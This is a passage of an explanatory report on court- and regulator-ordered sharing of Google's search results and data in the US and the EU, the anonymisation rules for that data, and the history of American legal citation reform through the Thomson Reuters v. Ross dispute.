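
Building an index takes years, and users who get poor results at the start may not come back. The judgment therefore requires Google to syndicate its results, supplying them live for a rival to use in its own product. Google must provide its ranked results from the crawled web, its help with correcting or expanding queries, and the local, map, image and other features it already gives existing customers.

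The 40% cap comes from the same testimony about the 80-20 problem. In principle, a rival should need Google for about a fifth of its queries. But nobody could tell the court exactly how rare a query had to be before a new index would fail on it, so Mehta doubled the figure for the first year. The court will decide how quickly the cap falls after that. Each licence runs for five years from signing, even if the judgment expires first. The judgment is due to expire in early 2032, so a licence signed just before then would last until about 2037.

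The plaintiffs originally wanted Google to supply results at marginal cost as well. Brave objected that newcomers would then just relabel Google's results, and that independent suppliers like itself could not match the price. The judge agreed but kept syndication, raising the price to one based on what Google's existing customers pay.

Google still objected to a price "no worse" than any other customer's. It gives discounts, sometimes to below marginal cost, to partners that also show its advertisements, and feared that rivals would claim the discount without showing the advertisements. The *Memorandum Opinion* dismisses this as unlikely because search engines earn their money from advertising. That is less certain for AI assistants, whose makers may charge subscriptions or sell their own advertising, and so want Google's results without its advertisements.

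### Who decides how the results look

Google's lawyer told the court that the company's usual contracts restrict how customers show its results. They may require a "Powered by Google" label, forbid changing the order, or forbid presenting the results differently from how Google does. A conventional search engine can work within those rules, but an assistant hardly can, because it has to rework the results into an answer with its own citations. Under such contracts, Google would have had a large say in how its competitors format citations.

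The plaintiffs warned of "a world of Google clones", and an OpenAI witness had testified that the company was not trying to recreate a page of ten blue links. Mehta refused to let Google dictate how other companies display its syndicated results. He allowed it to impose conditions no stricter than the least restrictive in any syndication contract it had when he entered the judgment. Microsoft's customers have no such protection and must show Bing's citations exactly as Microsoft supplies them.

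The protection depends on the terms of Google's most generous syndication contract, and the contracts are not public. If Google supplies Meta's chatbots under a contract that lets a model rework the results, a qualified competitor can demand the same freedom. But if every contract forbids reordering, Google could argue that the judgment permits that restriction for competitors too, despite the judge's reasons for rejecting it.

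It is also unclear which queries Google must answer. It has to answer only those from human users in the United States, and may refuse "synthetic" ones. The judgment does not define "synthetic", though Mehta used the word for made-up queries that a company runs to test or develop its own search engine. Queries that an assistant's model writes ought to qualify as coming from human users, since a person is waiting for the answer, but Google could object. The court will also have to settle whether five queries for one question count once or five times towards the cap.

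Google also has a faster system, FastSearch, which it uses for grounding and offers through its cloud service, Vertex. The judge did not order Google to syndicate FastSearch, which he found less reliable than ordinary Google Search. The plaintiffs had not asked him to stop Google from refusing rivals access to Vertex. Google may therefore still refuse a rival assistant the service designed for AI systems, even though the assistant can claim the results Google supplies to search engines.

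Qualified competitors cannot pass syndicated results on to other companies, and Google may apply its ordinary bans on scraping and indexing them. Google's lawyer also asked for a ban on training language models on them. The judge agreed, but only in a footnote to the *Memorandum Opinion*, where he wrote that the judgment should not permit such training and in his view did not. No clause of the judgment mentions training. The ban will be clearer if it appears in the standard licence, which the plaintiffs and the committee must draft with input from Google. Under such a ban, an assistant could use Google's results to answer a question, but its maker could not use them to train the next model. A rival may, however, use the click data to improve its algorithms.

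The judgment also lets Google keep or use the queries only as far as the most restrictive of its current syndication contracts allows. Without that rule, a company that bought Google's results would show its largest competitor what its users search for.

### The technical committee

A five-person technical committee, paid by Google, helps the plaintiffs enforce the judgment. The Justice Department, a group of states and Google each appoint one member. A majority of those three chooses the other two, so the government appointees can outvote Google's. Members need expertise in fields such as information retrieval, AI, economics and data security. They may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months unless the court approves.

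The committee can inspect Google's source code, interview its staff and investigate complaints. It also recommends security standards for rivals and audits how much they rely on Google's results. Specialists will therefore handle much of the detail, which partly addresses the objection that judges are bad at running markets. But Google may challenge in court any of the committee's recommendations on what the judgment requires. The plaintiffs argued in their written brief for more authority of their own, then conceded at the hearing that Google could object to almost anything. Both sides promised to bring only important disputes to Judge Mehta, who wrote that he was sceptical. In October 2026 they were still disputing implementation.

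### The appeals

Google also tried to avoid sharing anything while it appealed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* quotes a statement by Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, that handing proprietary information to competitors would cause "immediate and irreparable harm". Google has a point about timing, because rivals cannot unlearn what they find in the data if Google later wins. But delay also hurts rivals, because AI companies are choosing their search suppliers now. Google lost its request for a stay in May 2026.

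The government has also appealed, because Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for default placement. He feared that a ban would hurt browser developers and phone makers that depend on the money. A ban might also have enriched Google, since many of them would have kept it as the default without being paid. He was somewhat reassured by the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI, which gave Google's new competitors a better chance of bidding for defaults. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that he should first have decided whether a ban was necessary to restore competition, and that he wrongly put other considerations ahead of that goal.

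The outcome matters for data sharing because a rival needs its own users to keep improving. If Google keeps outbidding it for defaults, the rival will get few new queries and the data it received from Google will go out of date. The judge acknowledged that allowing the payments made data sharing more necessary, and said he would reconsider banning them if competition did not recover. Tech Policy Press doubts that the shared data can compensate for Google's continued ability to pay for defaults. Oral argument was still unscheduled in late October 2026, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

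## How the European Union makes Google share search data

The American order depends on a finding that Google broke the law, so Google could escape the order if an appeals court overturned that finding. In the European Union, Google has to share search data because of its size. The duty comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that places special obligations on very large platforms, known as gatekeepers.

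Under Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a gatekeeper that runs a search engine must give other search engines "ranking, query, click and view data" on request. It must offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and anonymise any personal data first. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.9.2023 designating Alphabet as a gatekeeper* (2023) applied the law to Google's parent company, and the duty took effect on March 7, 2024. Google's search engine is the only one with gatekeeper status.

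Unlike Judge Mehta, the Commission does not have to tie the sharing to harm from illegal conduct. Google's duty to share data applies even if it won its users through better engineering, and lasts as long as Google Search keeps its gatekeeper status.

Supporters also hoped that an ongoing duty to share data would work better than fines. According to IT-Online, the Commission has fined Google more than €8.2 billion for competition violations since 2017, and Google has appealed every time. The DMA has also been slow so far. Rivals could receive useful data in early 2027, almost three years after the duty took effect.

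Article 6(11) covers what people searched for, saw and clicked. Unlike the American judgment, it does not require Google to hand over its list of page addresses or supply live results, so a company that receives the data still needs an index.

### The dataset few companies wanted

Google opened a licensing programme the day before the duty took effect. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), each row of the data contained a query, a country, a device type and a search result, with the result's average rank and the number of times people had seen and clicked it. Google released the data quarterly, three months after each quarter ended, so a search made halfway through a quarter was 4.5 months old when a rival received it.

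Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calculated that this rule left out more than 99% of distinct queries but only 42% of all searches. The figures differ so much because most searches repeat a small number of common queries, such as "capital of switzerland", which rivals already answer well.

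Google's usual price for a company with less than €500 million in European search revenue was €3 per 1,000 distinct queries, or about €3.3 million for one quarter's full dataset. The largest companies would have paid about €9.9 million. Google also excluded AI chatbots. Potential buyers could inspect a free sample of 1,000 rows, but it contained only 58 distinct queries. Only one search engine paid for a larger sample, and the Commission found no meaningful uptake of the programme.

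The data itself was probably a bigger problem for rivals than the price they complained about. Even at a lower price, it would have mostly covered queries they could already handle, and it would have arrived several months late.

### What the Commission ordered

After two years of talks with Google, the Commission opened specification proceedings in January 2026. Such proceedings set out how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty, without deciding whether the company has broken the law, so they cannot end in a fine. The Commission adopted its decision on July 16, 2026, and its *Alphabet specification proceedings* summarises the terms.

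Google must now supply a record of each search instead of quarterly averages. The record includes the query as the user typed it, any correction, and the language, device type and approximate location. It also lists the results on the page, their positions, and what the user did with them, including the order of clicks, the time before returning to the results, and any scrolling or hovering.

In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Desfontaines gives an example of why it is useful to know how long a user stays on a page. He searched for "grand prix attack", a chess opening, and clicked on a chess.com page but left after 1.5 seconds. He then spent 37.8 seconds on a Reddit page before choosing a video. A simple count would record one click for each page, although he plainly found the first one unhelpful. Google will have to share these times, but only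 as broad ranges.

The data will arrive in daily batches. Each batch must be as fresh as the data Google uses to improve its own search, as far as technically feasible, but at least seven days old. The delay makes the records of little use for today's news, but it matters much less for learning which websites people trust or what they mean by an ambiguous phrase.

The order covers searches that lead to AI Overviews and the first query of each session in AI Mode. Rivals will learn where each advertisement appeared and how people responded to it, but not the web address it links to. The Commission considers Gemini a route into Google Search, but has left the sharing of Gemini's data to later talks. Until those talks produce a result, only Google can learn from Gemini's searches.

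### Who qualifies, and why chatbots do

An applicant must have offered a search engine in the EU for at least two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. It must also have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. Google may turn away companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data-protection risk.

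These rules suit established search engines and well-funded start-ups. Read literally, they would make an older company that has only just added search wait two years. A company such as Exa, which sells search to developers, might find it hard to show 50,000 users of its own. The Commission concedes that the rules will exclude some genuine newcomers, but suggests that they may benefit indirectly if the companies that supply their search results improve.

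Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, so their providers are not entitled to the data. The DMA's definition of a search engine, taken from an earlier EU law, covers a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, using any form of input and returning results in any format. The Commission reasoned that a chatbot with web search fits this definition because, although its language model writes the answer, a separate component crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks pages as a conventional search engine does.

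This reading is persuasive for an assistant that runs its own search. It is less obviously right for one that buys all its results from another company, although the decision allows a search engine to be part of a broader service. In August 2026, the Commission separately classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, after OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU.

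### Price, audits and permitted uses

Google wanted to charge according to the value of the data. Its staff estimated that value in several ways, and some estimates reached $20 billion to $25 billion. The Commission instead lets Google recover the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital used for sharing. The return cannot exceed Google's average cost of capital, and Google cannot charge for collecting the data.

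Recipients split the common costs equally. If the one-off common cost were €6 million, three recipients would pay €2 million each and twelve would pay €500,000 each, on top of their individual costs. The data may therefore still be expensive if Google expects few customers when access opens.

Google may charge very large companies, probably including Microsoft, an additional margin. Coniglio calls this discriminatory because most of the companies affected are American. The margin does reduce the risk of subsidising a competitor that could easily pay, a risk that is a weakness of the American remedy.

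Before receiving any data, a company must pass an independent audit of its safeguards and its plans for developing its search engine. It faces another audit within six months and then one every year. It must keep the data in a separate computing environment, delete it after 13 months, and never pass it on or combine it with other datasets. Each company can have access for up to five years.

Recipients may use the data to decide what to crawl, understand queries and rank results. They may not use it for advertising or consumer profiling, to copy Google's results systematically, or to train a general-purpose AI model. If OpenAI qualified, it could use the data to improve the search system behind ChatGPT, but not the language model that writes the answers.

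That boundary could cause problems for assistants. In a conventional search engine, a specialised model can learn from the data how to interpret a query. In an assistant, the general-purpose model usually writes the query, so using Google's data to improve this step could mean training the model that the ban covers. The simplest solution would be to have a separate model write the queries.

The five-year limit partly addresses Coniglio's objection to continuing supply, because a rival that has not attracted enough users of its own by then will stop receiving the data. Until then, though, it will receive daily data on how people responded to pages that Google paid to find and rank.

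Coniglio's warning that search could become a public utility also has some merit. The decision runs to more than 300 pages, and the Commission had to specify details as small as whether a user expanded an item on the page. The Commission also depended on Google for its evidence. In March 2025 it asked for a week of Irish search data, but it did not get effective access until July, and then it found inconsistencies.

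### Which queries survive anonymisation

Google must first remove account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that could connect a search to a person. It then applies three tests to each record.

The rare-term test requires every term in a query to have appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users in Europe over 13 months. A term can be a single word or an item such as a full name, street address or phone number. The length test removes queries longer than about 95% of distinct queries in the same language. For English, Desfontaines estimates that the limit is between 50 and 75 characters.

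The group test requires at least 1,000 signed-in users to have searched that day from the same region, in the same language and on the same type of device, though not necessarily for the same thing. The regions usually have between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants. If a group is too small, Google replaces the region with the country and counts again. If the group is still too small, Google deletes the record.

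Suppose five people in one Irish region search on the same day, and the limit for English is 60 characters. The queries and all the numbers below are invented.

| Query | Language and device | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| boiler loses pressure after bleeding radiators | English, phone | Kept: every word is common, the query has 46 characters and the group has 40,000 users |
| torvane tp7731 pump manual | English, phone | Deleted: only 22 people have searched for "tp7731" |
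| can my landlord keep the deposit if i move out two weeks early | English, phone | Deleted: the query has 62 characters |
| pogoda jutro ("weather tomorrow") | Polish, phone | Kept, but with the location widened to Ireland: the group has 600 users in the region and 9,000 in the country |
| ilm homme ("weather tomorrow") | Estonian, tablet | Deleted: the group has only 40 users in the whole country |

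If only four people had typed the boiler query in those exact words, Google would have left it out of its first dataset. A rival now receives it because Google has to count users for each word instead of the whole query. The change makes a large difference because 80% to 90% of distinct queries over 13 months come from a single user. According to Rijo, the Commission found that its rare-term test removes 10% to 20% of distinct queries, while Google's 30-user rule removes at least 90%.

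Losing the pump query matters even though the query is rare, because the model number distinguishes this manual from thousands of others. Error codes, the names of small businesses and unusual misspellings are also likely to disappear from the data. The rival might still learn the manual's address from the results of queries that remain in the data, since Google may have shown the same page to someone searching for "old water pump manual", but it would not learn that people searching for "tp7731" wanted that page.

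The question about the deposit contains no rare or sensitive terms and fails only because it is long. People often write to chatbots in full sentences, so the length test probably removes many of the searches that are most like the questions people ask chatbots.

After these deletions, Google restores some connections between searches. If someone searches for "boiler pressure" and then "boiler pressure dropping", Google links the two records because the second query contains the first. It may link up to three records this way. Rivals can then see how people refine a vague query, but not their wider search history.

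### The dispute over privacy

Google says the remaining data could identify people. Its engineers applied the Commission's April draft to a week of Irish searches and reported re-identifying several people in under two hours. Google's lawyers add that the law requires anonymisation before the data leaves the company. They argue that a contract cannot make up for data that still identifies someone, especially when the recipients are search engines with their own records on many of the same people.

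Some outsiders shared these concerns about the draft. Independent security researcher Lukasz Olejnik warned that it would release deeply private queries in a daily feed. TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying* (2026) reports that Brave's Josep Pujol also thought the draft would fail to prevent re-identification. Brave competes with Google and could apply for the data, so it had less reason than Google to exaggerate the danger. But it sells search results from its own index, and might not want its competitors to receive the data.

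The Commission then tightened the method. PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* explains that the April draft allowed location areas as small as three square kilometres and required only 50 users to share the same location, language and device. The final version uses much larger regions and a minimum of 1,000 users. Google's two-hour result is therefore weaker evidence against the method it now has to use than against the draft. Google's tests also used 10 to 15 engineers who were not subject to the contracts and audits that would constrain a real recipient.

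The two sides also apply different standards. The Commission wants to protect the person who searches, not everyone named in a query. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, the data may contain Mbappé's name but must not reveal who searched for him. The Commission also accepts that a small risk remains after the technical steps, provided the contracts and audits reduce it further.

*Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) criticised the draft for not defining an acceptable risk. The final decision defines it using three kinds of attack. An attacker must not have a significant chance of finding a chosen person's searches, or of identifying who made a randomly chosen search. Simple methods also should not identify large numbers of people. The Commission has not put a number on "significant", so its meaning can still be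 disputed.

The American judge gave the example of someone in a small town who searches for a rare disease. If only 30 people in Europe had searched for the disease by name, Google would delete the record. If 500 had, a rival would see the search, but not the person's other searches or any location more precise than a large region. A neighbour who already knew about the illness might guess who had made the search but would learn little from it.

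Google has a better argument about combinations of common words. A query that names a disease, a village and an employer could point to one person, even if more than 50 people had searched for each term separately. The length test makes such queries less likely, but at Google's scale some will still occur.

The Commission's experts focused on whether an attacker could link one person's separate searches. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs in which a number replaced each user's name. The number linked all of a user's searches, which together could reveal the user's identity. In the experts' test, guesses that two searches on a similar topic came from the same person were right as little as 10% of the time in a group of 1,000 queries. At that rate, an attacker who needed three independent guesses to be right would succeed once in 1,000 attempts. For unrelated searches, the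 guesses were hardly better than chance.

The results were worse for almost identical queries. Google found that the experts had reported a 20% success rate in a group of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. Linking near-identical queries reveals less about a person than linking unrelated ones, so the mistake does not invalidate the main result. But in a separate experiment that produced 30,000 possible groups of linked searches, the experts manually checked only the five most sensitive. The experiments are reasonable evidence that mass re-identification would be difficult, but only weak evidence that nobody would be exposed.

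Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. That would hide unusual wording but could change the meaning. In the Commission's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", with a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1, even though it no longer mentioned a bus. The Commission calculated that, over 13 months, fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep their original wording. It therefore judged that its own method preserved more of what rivals need.

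Both sides have possible conflicts of interest. The Commission paid Desfontaines to help design its method, and he had led a team at Google that advised on anonymisation. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the Commission's public consultation and paid several respondents for taking part.

Google also complains that users have not agreed to the sharing. A survey of Europeans in CIPL's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) gives this some support. It found that 66% expected their search history to stay between them and the provider, and 71% did not know that EU law might require sharing. Sharing anonymised data was acceptable to 35% and unacceptable to 36%. Better anonymisation could win over some doubters, but it would not make people aware of what happens to their searches.

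### Deadlines and the court challenge

The Commission gave Google until the end of August 2026 to submit an application form for review and publish instructions for applicants. Google appears to have met this deadline, since PPC Land reported on September 1 that companies could apply through an online form.

Google then had until September to provide draft licences, test samples and cost estimates, and until November to finalise the anonymised dataset. It is not publicly clear whether Google met either deadline. Google must make a final price offer by January 2027, when it must also begin sharing the data.

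On September 29, Google announced that it had challenged the decision in the EU courts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, as saying the order would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy". The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) adds that Google asked the General Court in Luxembourg to suspend the order while it considers the case. No ruling on that request had been reported by early December, and the January deadline will stand unless the court grants it.

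## The case for references issued by public bodies: legal citation reform

Data-sharing orders leave Google in charge of its index and require regulators to check what it hands over. A public body can avoid some of these problems by giving each document it issues a permanent reference before any private company does. Any index can then list the document under that reference, and anyone can cite it without a company's permission. This approach excludes most of the web, because it works only for documents that public bodies issue. Some American courts have used it since 1994. For a century before that, lawyers mostly cited cases by one private publisher's volume and page numbers.

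### How one publisher's page numbers became the official reference

American courts decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so a lawyer has to tell the judge exactly which decision, and which passage, supports an argument. Anyone may copy the decisions. In the country's early years, however, few courts published them officially, and private publishers filled the gap, as Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The West Publishing Company, now part of Thomson Reuters, came to dominate the business and prints state and federal decisions in the several series of volumes that make up its National Reporter System. Lawyers and judges worked from the same books, so West's volume and page numbers were convenient for pointing to a passage, and courts wrote them into their rules.

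Many states also stopped producing their own volumes and made West's the official version. Martin (2025), in *Open and Timely Public Access to Final, Citable U.S. Case Law*, counts at least 27 state high courts that still treat Thomson Reuters' volumes as official and require lawyers to cite them. Martin, who co-founded Cornell University's free legal website, found the same dependence among the federal courts below the Supreme Court, with only one exception.

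This gives Thomson Reuters control over a reference to public law. A competitor can get the opinions from the courts, but its customers still need West's page numbers to cite them. The competitor has to license the data from Thomson Reuters, as Lexis does, or buy the books and extract the numbers. Everyone also has to wait for the numbers, sometimes for months, because the publisher needs enough opinions to fill a volume.

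The Illinois Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Yarbrough v. Northwestern Memorial Hospital* can illustrate the three common kinds of reference. The number and page in the Westlaw example are invented.

| Kind | Reference | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter page | 104 N.E.3d 445, 448–49 | Volume 104 of West's North Eastern Reporter, third series. The case starts on page 445, and the passage is on pages 448 and 449. |
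| Westlaw number | 2017 WL 1234567, at *4 | Document 1234567 of 2017 in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' online service. The passage is on page 4 of Westlaw's electronic copy. |
| Neutral citation | 2017 IL 121367, ¶¶ 21-22 | Illinois Supreme Court, 2017, case number 121367, paragraphs 21 and 22. |

The Illinois court assigns the neutral citation and numbers the paragraphs, so a reader can find the passage in any accurate copy. But a reader looking for page 448 needs a copy that marks where West's pages begin. The Westlaw reference is the most restrictive of the three. Lexis can match a Westlaw number to its own copy of a case but cannot supply an equivalent for the page, according to Martin's *Where U.S. Judges Find the Law* (2026).

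### The lawsuits over star pagination

In June 1985 Lexis, then owned by Mead Data Central, planned to mark West's page breaks in its own copies of opinions. As the blog post *Star Pagination of Legal Materials* explains, a Lexis user could then have cited the exact page without opening one of West's volumes. West also had an online business to protect. A 1986 survey of 192 law firms found that Lexis outsold West's service, Westlaw, by eight to five.

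West sued Mead for copyright infringement, claiming to own its arrangement of the opinions into volumes but not the opinions themselves. A federal court in Minnesota ordered Mead to leave out the page numbers while the case continued. The order, which Oliver quotes in a partial dissent in *West Publishing Company v. Mead Data Central, Inc*, covered volumes going back to 1910.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the order in *West Publishing Company v. Mead Data Central, Inc* (Arnold, 1986). The court held that sorting and ordering the cases took enough originality to qualify for copyright, and that the page numbers expressed that arrangement. If Lexis marked every page, a user could work out the order of the cases in a volume and would have less reason to buy it. The decision was preliminary and addressed only whether West was likely to win. The companies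 went to trial in April 1988 but settled before a verdict.

Three years later the Supreme Court weakened West's position in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory. It held that copyright requires at least a little creativity and that hard work alone is not enough. The U.S. Department of Justice later argued in court that West's claim to its page numbers relied on the "sweat of the brow" theory that the Supreme Court had rejected.

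The U.S. Department of Justice had to address West's page numbers as an antitrust issue in 1996, when Thomson, another large legal publisher, bought West. The settlement that allowed the merger required Thomson to license star pagination to rival publishers for a fee, an early example of compelled sharing. Licensees avoided the risk of a lawsuit, but they had to pay for numbers that the department itself believed they could use without infringing any copyright. A small publisher might reasonably have preferred the fee to years of litigation against a much larger company.

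Two publishers of legal CD-ROMs, Matthew Bender and HyperLaw, went to court. In *Matthew Bender & Company, Inc. v. West Publishing Co* (1998), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that they could use star pagination without West's permission. A page break falls wherever the text fills a page, so the page numbers involved no creativity. The court added that a disc with star pagination did not copy West's arrangement, because it stored the cases in a different order, even if a determined user could reconstruct West's order from the page numbers.

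The Eighth Circuit had treated the page numbers as part of an arrangement that West had worked to create. The Second Circuit treated them as facts about where a text appeared, and thought the Eighth Circuit had rewarded West's labour in a way that *Feist* no longer allowed. The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement.

The dissent in *Matthew Bender and Company, Inc. v. West Publishing Co* objected that the ruling let rivals "appropriate the practical and commercial value of the West compilation". West's page numbers did have commercial value, but much of it came from court rules rather than West's skill as a publisher. Klein (1998), in *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Joel Klein on Bender v. West Decision*, described the numbers as the standard reference that courts widely required.

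In a companion case, the same court let HyperLaw copy factual details that West had added to opinions. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists these as lawyers' names, the later history of each case and references to other publications of it. RCFP's *West loses copyright fight over case pagination, annotations* (1998) quotes the court as calling West's choices "obvious, typical, and lacking even minimal creativity". HyperLaw had not asked to copy West's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of legal points, so the ruling left open whether others could copy them.

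The rulings gave publishers a right to use West's page numbers, but a new company still had to obtain the volumes and find every page break. Only the courts could remove that expense, by assigning their own references to their decisions.

### The campaign for neutral citation

In 1995 the American Association of Law Libraries endorsed a report that recommended neutral citation and explained how courts could introduce it. Each decision would be identified by the year, an abbreviation for the court and a number assigned in order of release. For example, *State v. Birchfield*, 2015 ND 6, is the sixth decision of 2015 from North Dakota's Supreme Court. The American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, soon backed a slightly different version, which the Justice Department endorsed.

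West campaigned against the change. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had considered a similar plan in 1994, but backed down after West organised what Martin calls "fierce opposition". West gave the court a telephone survey in which a large majority of the state's lawyers said they still preferred to work from books. The objection was reasonable in the mid-1990s, because lawyers using West's printed volumes needed a volume and page number, but it became much weaker as research moved online. Wisconsin adopted neutral citation in 2000, but required lawyers to give the print reference too.

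Louisiana had already adopted a public citation format in 1994. West could not stop it, but its lobbying affected the form of the citation. Louisiana used the court's existing case number instead of a new sequence. It also cited pages of the court's original document, because staff worried about having to number the paragraphs of judges' opinions, which some word processors of the time could not do automatically.

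Oklahoma also assigned neutral citations to its decisions going back to 1890 and put the decisions in a free public database. This addressed one of West's lasting advantages, because courts cite cases for decades after they are decided, and a system that covers only new cases leaves lawyers dependent on the printed volumes for everything earlier.

Illinois adopted neutral citation in 2011 and stopped printing official volumes. Its citations use case numbers, as Louisiana's do, because the five districts of its intermediate appeals court would have found it hard to share one sequence of numbers. Since 2016 the courts have authenticated their online decisions, so readers can check that a copy is genuine. Lawyers in Illinois do not have to add West's page numbers. When the Illinois Supreme Court released a defamation decision, *Glorioso v. Sun-Times Media Holdings*, in November 2024, the free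 services Google Scholar, Justia and CourtListener soon had the full text with its final citation. A company building an AI research tool could also have obtained both without going through Thomson Reuters.

North Carolina's Supreme Court adopted neutral citation in late 2019 and began using it in 2021. In January 2023, after an election had changed the court's political balance, it returned to volume and page numbers. The official reason was that numbering paragraphs had become too burdensome. Martin is sceptical, and points out that North Dakota had managed it for nearly three decades and more than a dozen other state courts for shorter periods. A court can abandon a reference system as suddenly as Microsoft closed its Bing APIs, but readers lose much less because the decisions remain public and North Carolina now publishes its official volumes online.

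Nebraska adopted a less disruptive method in 2017. It kept volume and page numbers but replaced the printed volumes with electronic ones, so each decision has its permanent page numbers when the court releases it. Lawyers could keep citing cases as before. The method suits states that still produce their own volumes, but the many states that left the job to West would have to take it back first.

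Counting both methods, more than 20 states now release decisions with everything a lawyer needs to cite them in their own courts. Martin still calls the overall results "disappointing", especially in the federal courts, and notes that Australia, Canada and Britain did much better.

He attributes part of the failure to the variety of formats. Ohio's reporter of decisions numbers every court's decisions in one sequence, so 2025-Ohio-718 is from an appeals court and 2025-Ohio-719 is from the state Supreme Court, but neither citation shows which court decided the case. Washington leaves paragraph numbering to the publisher of its printed volumes, so the free copies on the court's website lack the numbers that lawyers need. West, by contrast, offered one familiar system for the whole country, including old cases.

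The other problem was that law librarians and lawyers wanted the reform, but judges and their staff had to carry it out. It succeeded mainly where someone inside the court supported it. Judges need the law of many places to decide disputes, so they care more about the quality of their own research service than about how outsiders obtain their decisions. Martin's explanation is plausible, and it suggests that even a cheap reform can fail if the people who must do the work gain little from it.

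Neutral citations are also used less outside the state that issued them. When the US Supreme Court reviewed North Dakota's *Birchfield* decision in 2016, it cited passages by West's page numbers, although North Dakota had numbered every paragraph. Courts in states with neutral cit

ation are more likely to use one another's, and Vermont's rules direct lawyers to do so. A lawyer can find *Birchfield* by typing 2015 ND 6 into Westlaw, Lexis or Google Scholar, so familiarity probably explains more of the resistance than technical difficulty does.

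A public reference is also less useful if competitors cannot collect the documents in bulk. California and New York, the two most lucrative states for legal publishers, each contract with a commercial publisher to provide a free public database of official decisions. Individuals can read and cite decisions there, but the terms effectively prevent rival services from harvesting the database to build their own indexes.

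### What judges cite

When a judge cites a decision that has not appeared in a numbered volume, the citation usually contains a Westlaw or Lexis number, so it shows which service the judge used. Martin searched decisions from 2025 for these numbers. The justices of the US Supreme Court cited Westlaw many times and never cited Lexis. In the federal appeals courts, about 2,000 decisions cited Westlaw and fewer than 100 cited Lexis. In the states' highest courts, more than 1,000 decisions cited Westlaw and fewer than 100 cited Lexis, and most of the Lexis citations came from Montana and Virginia.

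CourtListener, the free database that Martin used for the other courts, has too few federal trial court decisions, so he searched Lexis instead. He found more than 90,000 opinions that cited a Westlaw number with a page in Westlaw's copy. Fewer than one-sixth as many cited a Lexis number with a page in Lexis's copy. A search of Westlaw for Lexis citations found only 1,438 opinions. The two searches give different estimates of how far Lexis trails, but both suggest that most trial judges use Westlaw.

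These counts suggest that judges adopt a company's reference when a court gives its decisions no public one. They do not measure how often judges ignore neutral citations, since the federal courts issue almost none and many of the cases behind the counts never had one.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia used a Thomson Reuters number to identify its own opinion in a lawsuit that Thomson Reuters had brought. In an order on April 27, 2026, the court's clerk asked both sides in the Third Circuit case *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) to discuss an opinion that the court had issued 20 days earlier, and identified it as 2026 WL 935309.

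### The Bluebook

Whoever sets the citation format can weaken a public identifier even after a court has issued one. Most American lawyers learn to cite from *The Bluebook*, a manual that the law reviews of Columbia, Harvard, Yale and the University of Pennsylvania compile and sell. Under its rules, writers use a neutral citation and paragraph number where a case has them, but also add West's reference if there is one, so a lawyer who follows the rules still needs access to West's numbers.

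The Bluebook's rules mostly cover punctuation, order and abbreviation, so it is unclear whether anyone can own them. Christopher Sprigman, a law professor at New York University, worked with students and the campaigner Carl Malamud on a free guide to the same system, which they planned to call *Baby Blue*. In late 2015, lawyers for the Harvard Law Review Association warned that the guide could infringe its copyright and trademark. The group published it in 2016 as *The Indigo Book*, in its own words and without the disputed name. The Bluebook's owners could protect their wording and brand, but because a free guide to the same format now exists, their control over the format depends mostly on law schools and courts continuing to prefer their manual.

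Research software has more direct influence, because many lawyers copy a passage together with its citation. When Martin tested this feature in 2020, Lexis let users copy the *Yarbrough* case with only its neutral citation. Westlaw always added the page numbers from West's volume, which Illinois courts do not require. Both services also added their own names to citations of federal statutes, which Martin calls "a form of branding". Lawyers can delete these additions, but the software's maker decides what appears by default.

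### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

A later dispute over an AI research tool concerned West's headnotes, which the 1998 rulings had left alone. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a search engine that would answer legal questions in plain language. It would return relevant passages from opinions and, unlike a chatbot, would not write any text itself. Ross already had about ten million opinions, which were free of copyright, but it also needed examples of questions with good and bad answers to train its program to tell them apart.

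Westlaw contained such examples, since each headnote states a point of law and links to the passage of the opinion that supports it. Ross asked for a licence to train its program on Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

Ross then hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. West's editors had in effect already matched the questions to answers.

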